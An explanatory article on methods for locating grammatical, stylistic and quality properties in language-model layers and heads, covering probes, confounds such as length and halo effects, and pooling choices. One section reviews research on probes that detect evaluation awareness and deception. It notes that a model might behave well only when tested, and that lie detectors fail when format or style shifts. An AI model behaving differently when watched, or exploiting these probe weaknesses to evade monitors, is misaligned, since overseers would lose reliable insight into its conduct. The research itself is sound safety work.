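# Locating linguistic and stylistic properties in the layers and attention heads of language models

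## What it means to locate a property in a language model

Locating a property in a language model means finding which of its layers or attention heads carry information about some feature of the text it is processing. The feature may be grammatical (the tense of a verb), stylistic (how heavily an author punctuates) or a judgement of quality (the score a rater gave an essay). Researchers record the numbers the model computes while it processes a set of texts, train small classifiers to predict the feature from those numbers, and compare how well the classifiers do at different layers or heads. They also plot the numbers, and sometimes change them to see whether the model's output changes.

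Papers often report findings in the form "style sits in the late layers". Such a claim can mean several things, each needing different evidence, and much of the difficulty in reading this research comes from not knowing which one the writer means. Telling them apart requires a rough picture of what happens inside the model.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that are often whole words and sometimes fragments. GPT-3, for example, splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics" (Millière, 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). For each token, the model looks up a vector, or list of numbers, called the token's embedding. In ModernBERT-base, a small model, this vector has 768 entries. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. After the last layer, a GPT-type model turns the vector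 at the last position into probabilities for the next token.

Every layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several attention heads working in parallel, and only these heads move information from one token position to another. A head gives each position it can draw on a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. It multiplies the vectors at those positions by a learned matrix and takes the weighted sum of the results. GPT-3 has 96 heads in each of its 96 layers, or 9,216 in all. In GPT-type models, a head can draw only on the current position and earlier ones. Encoders turn a text into vectors instead of continuing it, and their heads can draw on the whole text. Most of the early research studied BERT, an encoder from Google.

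The other part is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which many papers call the feedforward network. It processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to restore the original length. The numbers between the two multiplications are the model's neurons. From here on, "activation" means any vector that the model computes at a given layer and token position.

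Both parts add their output to the vector they started from. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, build their whole account of these models on that fact. The running sum at each token position is the residual stream. Write hₗ for its state after layer l, aₗ for the summed output of that layer's heads, and fₗ for the output of its MLP block, which runs second and takes hₗ₋₁ + aₗ as its input. Then

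hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + fₗ

and, applying the same rule over and over from the embedding h₀ up to, say, layer 20,

h₂₀ = h₀ + (a₁ + f₁) + (a₂ + f₂) + … + (a₂₀ + f₂₀).

The sum still includes the original embedding and everything each layer has added. Suppose a direction w picks out a property at layer 3, so that the dot product w·h₃ is high for texts that have the property and low for texts that lack it. At layer 20, w·h₂₀ equals w·h₃ plus whatever layers 4 to 20 added along w. If those layers write mostly in other directions, that addition is close to zero, and the property is about as easy to read at layer 20 as at layer 3, even though the layers in between did nothing with it. The stream has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which leaves plenty of room for layers to write in other directions. *Talking Heads*, a study of how layers communicate in two language models, found that early layers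 wrote features into small subspaces of the stream and later layers read them from there.

A vector added by one layer is not guaranteed to persist, since a later layer can add another that cancels it. The equation is also exact only for models that rescale only the input to each part, as modern ones do. Early transformers such as BERT rescaled the sum after every addition, so the earlier terms remain but in different proportions.

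### Grammar, style and quality

Linguistic properties are facts about the grammar of a word or sentence, such as part of speech, tense or syntactic role (whether a noun is the subject or the object). Usually a single word determines the property. For example, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*, labelled each sentence as past or present by the verb of its main clause. But other words can also indicate the label. In 95.2% of their test sentences, the tense of the main verb was also the majority tense of the sentence, so a plain average of word vectors did very well on the task even though it ignores word order.

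Style is harder to define, and linguists don't agree on a definition. In *A Survey on Representing Linguistic Style*, Wegmann, Aggazzotti and colleagues use a working definition of style as distinctive patterns in the language of a person, social group, genre or other object of study. These patterns can occur at any level from spelling to discourse, and they may correlate with meaning but should not mainly reflect it. This definition covers an author's personal habits, formality and the conventions of a genre. The survey opens with a joke from 2020 about a graduate student who feels like the victim of a home invasion during a video call with his advisor. When GPT-5.2 is asked to rephrase the joke in the style of Wikipedia, the student experiences "an intrusion into his private living space", which keeps roughly the same content but changes the style.

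Style is a property of a stretch of text. Some of the features that have worked best for telling authors apart are the frequencies of function words (such as prepositions and conjunctions) and of short runs of characters, and these frequencies can't be measured from a single word. Looking for style in a model therefore requires either combining the activations of many tokens into one vector, which is called pooling, or finding a position where the model has already combined the information.

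In this research, text quality is a score that people gave. *Inside the Scorer* (Huang, Wang and Hsieh, 2026), for example, uses 75 responses from an English test for college students in Taiwan, with an overall band on a five- or six-point scale and separate criteria such as grammar, vocabulary and cohesion. A probe that predicts these scores detects something correlated with the raters' judgement. This may well be style, since Wegmann and colleagues note that style influences human ratings of quality.

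### Decodable, computed, used

A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a property of a text from a model's activations, while the model stays frozen. If the probe predicts well on texts it was not trained on, the property is decodable at the place the activations came from.

Saying that a property is "at" layer 20 can mean several things. The weakest is that the property can be decoded at that layer. It can also mean that the model computes the property there, with the layer's attention heads or MLP block adding information that the residual stream did not yet contain in that form. Or it can mean that the model uses the property there, so that changing the information at that layer would change the output.

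A probe can recover punctuation density, the number of punctuation marks in a passage divided by its number of tokens, from the average of the passage's token embeddings before any layer has run. The average contains each type of token in proportion to its share of the passage, so the probe needs only a direction along which punctuation marks score high and all other tokens score low. Because the embeddings remain in the residual stream, the same method may still work at layers 5 and 20. A researcher who probes only layer 20 may therefore get a good score even though that layer did not compute punctuation density.

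Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026) report a consistent result in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*. They trained probes on averaged activations at every layer of four models: three versions of ModernBERT, each fine-tuned to recognise whether two passages have the same author, and an off-the-shelf search model not trained on that task. The best R² (the share of the variation that the probe accounts for) was between 0.47 and 0.50 in all four models for the frequency of full stops, and 0.46 or 0.47 for colons. The layer-by-layer maps of the three fine-tuned models looked nearly identical. An R² of 0.5 is well short of perfect, so recovering these frequencies with a probe is evidently harder in practice than in theory. Even so, such maps don't identify any layer as the one that computes punctuation density.

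Now suppose a layer does compute punctuation density. For example, a head in layer 8 of a GPT-type model might put its attention weight on punctuation marks and add to the last token's residual stream a vector that grows with their share of the text, information that layers 1 to 7 had not brought to that position. This could help the model predict whether a comma comes next. If the model is asked to grade an essay and no later component carries that vector through to the grade, changing the vector does not change the grade. Punctuation density is then computed at layer 8 and decodable from there on, but unused for grading. A claim that the model uses a property has to name the output, because the model may still use punctuation density to predict commas.

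The fine-tuned models of Kulumba and colleagues show that how well a property can be decoded from a model's activations can differ greatly from how much the model uses it. The models shared a backbone, training data and training objective, but some compared two passages piece by piece while another compared one averaged vector for each. The model that compared token by token retrieved the right passages about four times as often. Activation patching, which replaces activations in one run with those from another, showed that the authorship information became decisive around layer 10 in the averaging model and around layers 15 and 16 in the others. The probe maps did not reveal this difference. However, the patching swapped whole activations, so it does not show whether punctuation density was part of what mattered. The paper calls a high R² necessary but not sufficient for use. Even "necessary"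 seems too strong for measurements made with linear probes, because a linear probe may miss a property that is present in a form a later layer can use.

A layer can also use a property without computing it, by drawing on what the embeddings or an earlier layer supplied, and this is probably common. A single property may therefore have three different maps, showing where it is present, where it is computed and where it is used.

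Some papers infer where a model processes a property from where that property can be decoded. *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025) searched a model for neurons whose activity differs with literary style. It found statistically significant differences in 27,122 of the 32,768 neurons it analysed in layers 16 to 23, though the average difference was only about a tenth of a standard deviation. It concluded that style processing occurs mainly in late layers. The differences are evidence that style can be decoded from those neurons, but they don't establish that those layers do the processing, since a neuron in layer 18 also responds to what layers 1 to 17 added.

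Whether a probe can decode a feature depends partly on how the feature is defined. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue that a claim about how a model represents a feature is well defined only for a stated model, location, definition of the feature and dataset. Their best example is a small GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to distinguish white stones from black ones were 62–75% accurate. When the researchers kept the same model and board but relabelled the stones as "mine" and "yours", the probes reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers.

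### From image classifiers to essay scores

According to Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021), the first studies of this type date from 2015 and trained classifiers on fixed word vectors. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) applied the idea to the layers of deep image classifiers. They compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the model. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the probes' error fell almost continuously, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block.

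A layer cannot contain more information about the picture than the layer before it, but they argued that it can put that information in a form that is easier to read. A photograph of a lion printed as a page of hexadecimal digits contains the same information as the photograph, but a person in the savannah could not decode it fast enough to escape. A linear probe measures how easy the information is to read, so its results can improve from one layer to the next even though no information is added.

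Two years later Conneau and colleagues introduced a common set of tests for ten sentence properties, including length, tense, subject number and parse tree depth, with 100,000 training sentences for each. They compared whole-sentence vectors from models older than the transformer, so they hardly examined layer depth. The BERT studies of 2019 focused on it. Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What Does BERT Learn about the Structure of Language?*, found surface features in the bottom layers, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, reported a similar order. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) found grammatical knowledge in the attention weights as well. Rogers (2020), in *A Primer in BERTology*, surveyed more than 150 studies of BERT.

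Later work has questioned this neat layering. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) cites work from 2022 that attributed some of the reported layer effects to artefacts of position and training, and work from 2024 that found grammatical features spread throughout GPT-2. Meanwhile, some researchers moved from grammar to style and quality. Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Activations as Features*, predicted essay scores from single attention heads. Kulumba and colleagues' authorship study followed in May 2026, and in October Huang and colleagues probed and steered 25 models while the models scored essays.

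### What people want the maps for

The most modest use of locating a property is to choose which layer's activations to build a classifier or search engine on. The last layer is often a poor choice. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) found that the best depth was around 70% of the way up in Qwen3 models and near 50% in Llama3 and Gemma3, and that picking the best layer and component improved results on a multilingual benchmark by up to 4 percentage points. For this purpose, the property only needs to be decodable from the activations, whether or not the model itself uses it.

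Steering requires more than finding a layer where a property can be decoded. It adds a chosen vector to the activations during a run to make the output, say, more formal, and the vector has no effect unless later layers respond to it. Lee and colleagues report that for sentiment and for reducing toxic language, probe scores and steering effects both peak in the middle layers, so the layers where a property is most decodable are sometimes a fair guide to where to steer.

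Checking automated essay scorers is the most demanding use and has the most at stake for other people. A testing company that lets a language model grade an exam wants to know that the grammar mark depends on the essay's grammar. Huang and colleagues could decode the human score for the longest writing task in all 25 of their models. But when they took essays with deliberately damaged grammar and pushed the activations along the "grammar" direction, the model's score moved only about 2% more than it did with a mismatched direction such as "vocabulary".

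## Choosing texts and labels that isolate the property

A probe learns whatever in the activations best separates the labels. If the good essays in a collection are also the long ones, a probe meant to detect quality may detect length instead, and researchers can't tell from its score which it found. Length is then a confound, a feature of the texts that varies with the property and can be mistaken for it. Researchers protect against confounds mainly by choosing texts and labels carefully before they record any activations.

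### What the label records

Genre is a more subjective label than punctuation density, which a short program can compute, or authorship, which is printed on the title page. *Looking for the inner music* (Hicke and Mimno, 2025), a study of literary style, uses 30 novels in five genres. Hicke and Mimno followed Project Gutenberg's genre tags and kept a book only if Goodreads users' tags agreed, so the labels reflect how modern readers classify the books. The novels date from 1726 to 2003, but all the fantasy novels are from before 1925, so a probe for fantasy could partly be detecting old-fashioned English. Hicke and Mimno don't consider this a flaw, because genres do flourish in particular periods. That is reasonable for classifying books, but a claim about where a model encodes genre requires separating genre from period.

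Even an undisputed label can stand for more than one property. Wegmann and colleagues took style models trained to tell individual authors apart and ran them on essays from the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The resulting vectors clustered by the writers' native language. If the training pairs rarely contrast two authors from the same group, a model can separate the authors by group features alone and need not learn what distinguishes individuals. Wegmann and colleagues propose stating whose style is under study (a person's, a group's or a genre's) and including pairs of authors from the same group.

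### The halo effect in quality scores

Raters rarely judge one aspect of an essay in isolation. In *Pursuing fair writing assessment*, 200 trainee teachers each assessed four stories that sixth-graders had written in a foreign language. Comparison with expert ratings showed a halo effect, in which the quality of one aspect, most often spelling or vocabulary, influenced the teachers' marks for others. A "grammar" score therefore partly reflects the rater's overall impression.

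A probe can predict an essay's score on one trait by recovering only its overall quality. Much of this research uses ASAP, a public collection of school essays. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2021) found that every trait score in ASAP correlates above 0.7 with the overall score. Suppose the correlation for grammar is exactly 0.7. A probe that recovers the overall score perfectly, and nothing specific to grammar, then reaches an R² of 0.7² = 0.49 on the grammar score. An R² of 0.45 for grammar would therefore not be evidence that the model encodes grammar. The same overlap appears when language models grade essays. In *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026), models prompted only for an overall score sometimes matched the human trait scores better than when prompted for the trait itself.

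Some of this correlation is real, since students with good grammar tend to have good vocabularies too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) defines halo as the correlation among a rater's sub-scores beyond what true ability explains, but its estimates depend heavily on which scores the statistical model is fitted to. For the same trained ASAP raters, halo was between 0 and 0.26 when the model was fitted to the human scores alone, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when it was fitted to human and machine scores together. Whether the correlation comes from ability or halo, it lets a probe for overall quality pass as a probe for grammar, so a probing study doesn't have to separate the two causes. It can predict the grammar score from the overall score and train the probe on what is left over. This removes some real grammar, since good grammar raises the overall score, but whatever the probe still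 predicts is specific to the trait.

Researchers with too few human raters may use a language model to assign the labels. Sunkavalli had 12 models score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Each model's scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, but the average score differed between models by up to 219 points. If a study labels every essay above 600 "good", the labels therefore depend largely on which model is the grader. One severe model failed essays that had passed by the human score, and these made up 56% of the whole set. Splitting the essays at each grader's own median would remove the differences in severity, but graders would still disagree about which essays are better. Scoring each trait in a separate call also helps. In Sunkavalli's test, it roughly halved the halo effect, in which a grader's impression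 of one trait influences its scores for the others.

### Length, in a worked example

Suppose a test set contains 100 good essays and 100 poor ones, and that 80 of the good essays and 20 of the poor ones exceed 300 words. The rule "longer than 300 words means good" classifies 80 good essays and 80 poor ones correctly, or 80% of the total. A probe that scores 82% classifies four more essays correctly than this rule does.

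By itself, the 82% accuracy is almost no evidence that the probe detects quality, because a probe that follows length can reach it too. The rule that longer essays are better works for 160 of the 200 essays and fails for 40, the short good ones and the long poor ones. A probe that follows length might get 164 right, all of the 160 and 4 of the 40, and a probe that ignores length might get the same total by being right about 82% of the time on both groups.

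A length-matched test set distinguishes essay quality from length. It contains 20 good and 20 poor essays on each side of the 300-word line, so length no longer predicts the label. A stricter test keeps only the 40 essays for which length predicts the wrong label.

| Test set | Word-count rule | Probe that follows length | Probe that ignores length |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 essays | 80% | 82% | 82% |
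| 80 length-matched essays | 50% | 55% | 82% |
| 40 essays that break the rule | 0% | 10% | 82% |

Matching essays by length leaves less data. With 80 essays, guessing would score between about 39% and 61% in 95% of tests, so 55% is indistinguishable from chance. Two length bins also match the essays only roughly, because the good essays in the long bin may still be longer than the poor ones. A low score on the matched set doesn't prove that the activations lack information about quality, because training on unmatched essays rewards a probe for using length. A probe trained on matched essays may do better with the same activations.

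*Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (2024) found strong correlations between essay length and human scores in ASAP, both overall and for individual traits. It attributes this to better students writing more in the time allowed. If so, length is partly an effect of the ability that the raters are scoring. Matching essays on length then changes the probe's task to ranking essays of equal length, which is narrower than measuring quality.

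Some studies remove length from the activations instead of discarding texts. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) trained probes to detect dubious claims about research methods, but these were shorter than the plausible claims in all three subject areas. Length alone gave an AUC of 0.81. (AUC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Removing the direction in the activations that best tracked length lowered the probe's AUC on a new subject area from 0.92 to 0.79. This method removes only what varies linearly with length, so some of the remaining above-chance performance could still come from length. Testing on a new subject area could not rule out length by itself, because the dubious claims were shorter there too.

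Balancing the length of texts does not control for their vocabulary. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026), question length did not differ significantly between six levels of difficulty, but a classifier that used only word frequencies identified the level 73% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

### Keeping authors, books and essay questions apart

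Topic is harder to balance than length. If one author writes about the sea and another about drawing rooms, a probe can separate them by subject matter. Wegmann and colleagues describe training sets that counter this with texts by different authors on roughly the same topic, or with near-exact paraphrases from a language model. A probe can also identify a book by its edition's quotation marks or chapter headings rather than its style. This is a good reason to clean the texts as Hicke and Mimno did, who standardised the punctuation and stripped headings, footnotes and formatting marks by hand.

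A random split can put passages from one novel in both the training and test sets. Because these passages share characters, places and a plot, a probe can then succeed by recognising the novel. A grouped split prevents this by assigning whole groups of texts to one set or the other. For tense or formality, texts should be grouped by author, which also keeps each book's passages together. Essay scores require grouping by both student and essay question, since each question brings its own vocabulary and often its own typical score. A probe for author identity needs the same authors in both sets, so texts should be grouped by book instead. Rewritten versions of a text should go in the same set as the original.

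Hicke and Mimno split their authorship corpus by book. The corpus has 81 novels published between 1839 and 1937, three by each of 27 authors, cut into single sentences of 20 to 50 words. They held out one novel per author from training. From each of the other 54, they drew 540 sentences for training and 34 for validation, and they tested on 101 unused sentences from every novel. They fine-tuned whole models to name the author instead of training probes, but the reason for splitting by book also applies to probes.

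The two best models, Llama-3 8B and Flan-T5 XL, identified the author of more than half the test sentences. Every method tested, including two that only count words, was more accurate on novels partly included in training than on withheld novels. Some of what looks like an author's style is therefore particular to one book, which a random split would have hidden. On the withheld novels, both models were still about 6.5 times as accurate as random guessing. Names contributed little to this accuracy. Masking all proper nouns lowered it by about 9% for Llama and 4% for Flan-T5.

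### Texts the model has memorised

A language model may have seen a novel in its original training data even if the novel is withheld from the probe's training. Hicke and Mimno checked for this by asking each model, before any fine-tuning, who wrote each excerpt. Llama-3 8B named the right author for 33.11% of them. Its accuracy was 88.45% for Charles Dickens and 1.3% for Marie Corelli, and it tended to be higher for authors with longer Wikipedia pages (a correlation of 0.65). Flan-T5 XL named the right author for only one excerpt in the test set.

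They conclude that Llama had memorised many of the texts, because they assume an untuned model is unlikely to have a stylistic profile of each author. That assumption is debatable for Dickens, since the training data presumably include plenty of imitation and discussion of his prose. But the results after fine-tuning fit memorisation well. The fine-tuned model attributed 134 Dickens sentences correctly, and the untuned model had already named him for 133 of them.

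Recognition of the source text can undercut a claim about which layers represent style. A probe that separates Dickens from Corelli in Llama's activations may be detecting that the model has recognised a famous book, and the layer where the probe works best would then be where recognition shows up. It is easy to test whether the model can name the author of each excerpt, and a study can report probe scores separately for the excerpts it can and cannot attribute. But failure to name the author doesn't rule out a weaker form of recognition. Unpublished texts, or texts written after the model's training data were collected, are safer.

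Quality labels have the same weakness. In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) had DeepSeek R1 rate 30 texts, from novels by Nobel laureates to anonymous forum posts. Its written reasoning included the name of the author or work for six of them, all in the top two of six tiers. The four recognised texts in the top tier averaged 9.5 out of 10, while the unrecognised one, from James Baldwin's *Giovanni's Room*, got 8. Moëll also wrote imitations of the five top-tier authors, which scored 1.5 points below the originals on average, but he notes that the imitations are worse prose, so it is unclear whether recognition raised the scores. Even so, a probe trained to separate the top tiers from the rest could do well by detecting familiar texts.

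### Pairs that differ in one respect

Paired texts remove many confounds because the two texts share a topic, a task and most of their wording. People can write the pairs, or a language model can rewrite existing texts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), for instance, used 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair set the same task and are similar in length and style, but one presents the task as a test and the other as an ordinary request for help. The average difference in activations between the two texts in each pair gives a direction for the property.

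Such a direction may still reflect the prompt's wording rather than the concept. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) found that directions built from different phrasings of the same concept were far less aligned than directions built from one phrasing on separate halves of the items. Averaging over several phrasings helps, but adding more items in the same phrasing doesn't.

Rewriting by a model introduces artefacts. When *RATE* (2024) had a model change the sentiment of texts, a neutral question about folding clothes came back with the phrase "annoyingly the same size". *RATE* therefore rewrites each text twice, first to change the attribute and then to change it back, and compares the two rewrites, so that both texts in the comparison have been through the model. Comparing a human original with a single rewrite adds machine origin as a confound. Huang and colleagues'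 essays have this asymmetry, since students wrote the originals and Llama 3.3 damaged them on one criterion at a time.

Even a careful edit is hard to confine to one property. Changing "She walks to school" to "She walk to school" leaves every word correctly spelled, but the missing letter could also be a typing error. The edit also makes the sentence less fluent, meaning that a language model assigns it a lower probability. A misspelling lowers the probability too, so a probe trained on grammar pairs can succeed by detecting improbable text of any kind. In Huang and colleagues' short-answer task, the directions for grammar and spelling were statistically indistinguishable, although two trained raters had correctly named the damaged criterion every time. Testing a grammar probe on pairs that differ only in spelling would show how much of its score comes from detecting errors in general.

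### Safety probes that tracked format

AI safety researchers use probes to find out whether a model distinguishes tests from real use, because a model that does might behave well only during tests. To check for simple confounds, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compared its probes with classifiers that used only prompt length or special tokens. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) tested a less obvious confound, layout.

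She began with the usual contrast between questions from three standard benchmarks and the opening messages of real chatbot conversations from ShareGPT. The benchmark questions were longer, with a median of 248 characters against 113, so she sorted the prompts into 30 length bins and drew equal numbers of both kinds from each bin, which left 1,076 of each. She then trained linear probes on the last-token activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Finally, she had another model rewrite user messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.

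At layer 24, the probe classified 98.8% of the benchmark questions as evaluation and none of the original user messages. When the user messages were rewritten in a multiple-choice layout, it classified 94.5% of them as evaluation. Rewriting them in a formal academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect, so the probe was tracking format rather than formality. The error rate on the messages with the new layout was nearly the same at every reported layer between 8 and 31. A depth profile of this probe would therefore have shown where multiple-choice layout can be detected.

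A person might also take one of the rewritten messages for a test question, because layout is a clue that a test is under way. The mistake is serious only if the probe is supposed to detect something beyond layout. Devbunova then retrained the probe on all four combinations of format and context, using lines from a dialogue benchmark as the casual evaluation prompts. The error on rewritten messages fell to 7.2%, which she takes as a sign that the probe had learned context. But it may instead have learned to recognise ShareGPT's subject matter, since all the deployment prompts in this training set began as ShareGPT messages and none of the evaluation prompts did. The retrained probe also classified all 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as ordinary use.

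Probes for lying have had a similar problem. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models, which answered truthfully as a helpful assistant and falsely in roles such as a flat-earther. The instructions at the top of the prompt therefore predicted the label perfectly. When the researchers placed true and false answers under the same role-play instructions, many of the eight published probes they tested failed.

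They also built test sets in which truth and a suspected confound predict opposite labels, as in the last row of the essay table. In one of them, the model has to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The true answer appears as "(13)", which breaks the formatting rule, and the false one as "[11]", which obeys it. A probe that tracks obedience to instructions labels the true answer false and the false one true. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of three such tests. A new probe, trained on elementary facts together with answers that conflicted with an instruction, passed all three.

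Style also causes false alarms. *Position* (2026) found that published deception probes often fire on sarcasm and on deceptive lines that a model is only reciting or translating. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports AUCs of at least 0.998 for probes on Google's Gemma 3 models, but these collapsed when the style of the texts changed. Training on texts in several styles brought the average AUC back to around 0.98, even on styles absent from training. The activations evidently contained the information, but the original training texts were too uniform in style for the probes to separate deception from style.

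## Recording activations: site, token position, prompt and scaling

Once the texts and labels are ready, the researcher runs each text through the model and stores some of the vectors it computes. The researcher has to choose a site in the model, a token position, a prompt to put around the text, and how to scale the vectors. Each choice can change the layer at which a property seems to appear, even with the same model and texts.

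### The residual stream, heads and neurons

Llama-2-7b-chat, one of the models that Chi and colleagues probed for essay scores, has 32 layers with 32 heads each. Its residual stream is 4,096 numbers wide. At every token position each head produces 128 numbers, so the 32 heads in a layer produce 32 × 128 = 4,096. An output matrix mixes these numbers before the layer adds them to the stream. The number of MLP neurons varies more between designs, so the table uses a common ratio, with an MLP block four times as wide as the stream.

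| Site | Numbers at one token position | How many such sites |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 4,096 | 33 (the embedding, then one after each layer) |
| Output of one attention head | 128 | 1,024 |
| One MLP neuron | 1 | 524,288 (16,384 in each layer) |

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a good probe score after layer 20 may come entirely from information that earlier layers put there. To isolate layer 20's contribution, a researcher can subtract the state after layer 19 from the state after layer 20. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) analysed such contributions in a Llama model and found that they cluster in roughly 500 to 800 of the 4,096 dimensions.

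A head's output excludes the running sum in the residual stream, so a good score there means that the head gathered the property at that layer. The head may still have only copied the property from the current position, if it puts all its attention weight there. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, compared attention outputs with the residual stream in BERT and several newer models. In the middle layers, probes identified a word's base form ("walk" for "walked") with roughly 0.2 to 0.4 accuracy from attention outputs and 0.6 to 0.9 from the residual stream. For inflection, such as tense or number, accuracy was between 0.7 and 1.0 at both sites. We would expect the gap for base forms if the embedding supplies the word's identity and the heads have little need to fetch it again.

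A neuron's activation is a single number, so a researcher can compare its average between two groups of texts without training a probe. But testing many neurons can produce many false positives. If someone assigned labels at random and tested all 524,288 neurons at the usual 5% threshold, about 26,000 would show a significant difference.

Researchers can also record the attention weights instead of the vectors they combine. In *Probing LLMs for Multilingual Discourse Generalization Through a Unified Label Set*, Eichin, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this to detect relations between passages, such as cause or condition. They kept each head's largest weight within the first passage, within the second, and between the two, so a model with 1,024 heads would give 3,072 numbers. A probe on the attention weights of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model identified the relation 49.1% of the time, slightly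 better than a system trained for the task (47.9%). This result shows that where the heads attend depends on the relation, but it doesn't show what information they copy from those positions.

### Last token or average: the comma example

Texts differ in length and a probe needs an input of fixed size, so most studies either keep the vector at the last token or average the vectors of all tokens. Suppose researchers want to find where a GPT-type model encodes comma frequency, the share of a text's tokens that are commas. A text of 200 tokens with 12 commas has a comma frequency of 0.06. As with punctuation density, the average of the input embeddings already contains this share at layer 0, because the comma's embedding has a weight of 0.06 in that average.

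At layer 0, the last token's vector is only that token's embedding. If every text ends in a full stop, this vector is the same for all of them, and a probe can do no better than guess. Information about comma frequency can reach the last position only through an attention head. In a 200-token text with 12 commas, a head that spread its weight evenly would put 6% of it on commas and could write that share to the last position as early as layer 1. A head that weighted each comma ten times as heavily as any other token would put 120/(120 + 188), or 39%, of its weight on commas. In a text of the same length with four commas, it would put 17% on them, so its output would also rise with comma frequency.

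If the first head of this kind sits in layer 8, the last-token profile stays at chance through layer 7 and then jumps, while the averaged profile is high from layer 0. A paper using the last token would report that comma frequency "emerges at layer 8", while one using averages would report that it is "encoded from the input". Both measurements are correct, because the last-token profile shows when a summary of the text reaches the last token, and the averaged profile shows whether the tokens together still contain the information needed for that summary.

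Bollepally, Muralee and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs differentiate linguistic traits internally?*, averaged activations over the tokens of each sentence, using 20 idioms ("bite the bullet") and 20 plain sentences ("the dog is outside"). In Gemma-3-1B the best layer was layer 0, with an accuracy of 0.85, or 34 sentences out of 40. They took this to mean that category information is most accessible in early layers. But an average of input embeddings reflects only which tokens occur, so the probe must have separated the two groups by vocabulary. In Llama-3.2-1B accuracy peaked at 0.975, or 39 out of 40, between layers 12 and 16. I would not base a theory of architectural differences on a gap of five sentences.

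Averaging also discards token order. "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" contain the same tokens, so their averaged embeddings are identical and no probe at layer 0 can distinguish the two sentences. The averages can differ after the first layer, because "dog" has only "The" before it in one sentence and "The cat chased the" in the other. A property that depends on token order, such as syntactic role or sentence rhythm, can therefore seem to appear in a later layer than one that depends on token counts, even when both are measured from averages.

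Averaging activations across tokens also weakens brief signals. If a feature appears in only 3 tokens out of 300, averaging shrinks it to a hundredth of its size. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes the usual remedy, max pooling, which keeps the highest value in each dimension but is more sensitive to outliers. In that paper, max pooling worked best for detecting social and governance topics, while the last token's activation worked best for environmental topics.

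The first token needs separate treatment. In a GPT-type model it can attend only to itself, and in many models it is the same start marker for every text. Its activations can also be far larger than those of other tokens. If its value is 3,000 in a dimension where other tokens are near zero, the average is about 30 for a text of 100 tokens and about 10 for a text of 300. A probe can then use the average to predict text length, the confound that matching was meant to remove. Dropping the first token before averaging prevents this.

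For plain detection, the choice between the last token and the average often matters little. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 ways of pooling activations on 17 concepts in three models. The mean AUC was 0.770 for the average, 0.764 for the last token and 0.502 for the first token. The last token did better than the average in Llama-3.1-8B but worse in Mistral-7B. Scores also differed widely between concepts. Academic tone was near the ceiling with most methods, but the task was to tell scientific abstracts from Reddit posts. Hedging scored 0.41 and causation 0.39, which Agarwal attributes to the models' representations. However, if the representations lacked the information, the AUC should be about 0.5. Both concepts used passages paired with near-identical rewrites. If cross-validation separated the pairs, the probe would have learned the opposite label from each test passage's twin,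 which could explain scores below 0.5.

Smaller comparisons gave similar results. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026) found that averaging raised the AUC for sentiment by 0.006 to 0.015, but none of the gains were significant. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026), averaging only the last few tokens was competitive with using the last token on one dataset and often worse on another. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) preferred averages for capturing which language a text is in, because the last token is sensitive to closing punctuation. Someone building a classifier can try both methods, but someone locating a property has to decide which question to ask, because two similar peak scores can come from very different depth profiles.

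### Showing the text or asking for a judgement

When a model receives only an essay, it predicts how the essay continues from the essay's last token. If the prompt then says "Please evaluate the above essay", the model starts its evaluation from the last token of that instruction, so it would help for attention heads to bring information about the essay's quality there. Chi and colleagues recorded activations at that position, and their average agreement with human scores (quadratic weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) fell from 0.652 to 0.527 when they removed the essay question and the instruction.

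In a GPT-type model, an instruction can change the activations on an essay's tokens only if it comes before the essay, because the model's heads can't draw on later positions. If the instruction comes after the essay, averaging over the essay's tokens gives the same numbers as leaving the instruction out.

Asking the model for a judgement also changes what a probe's high score means. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) recorded the residual stream at the position where the model predicts a rating digit. A probe at that position may be decoding the rating the model is about to give. This is useful for studying how a model grades, but it is weak evidence that the model registers quality whenever it processes an essay. Recording activations for the same text with and without the request distinguishes between these two explanations.

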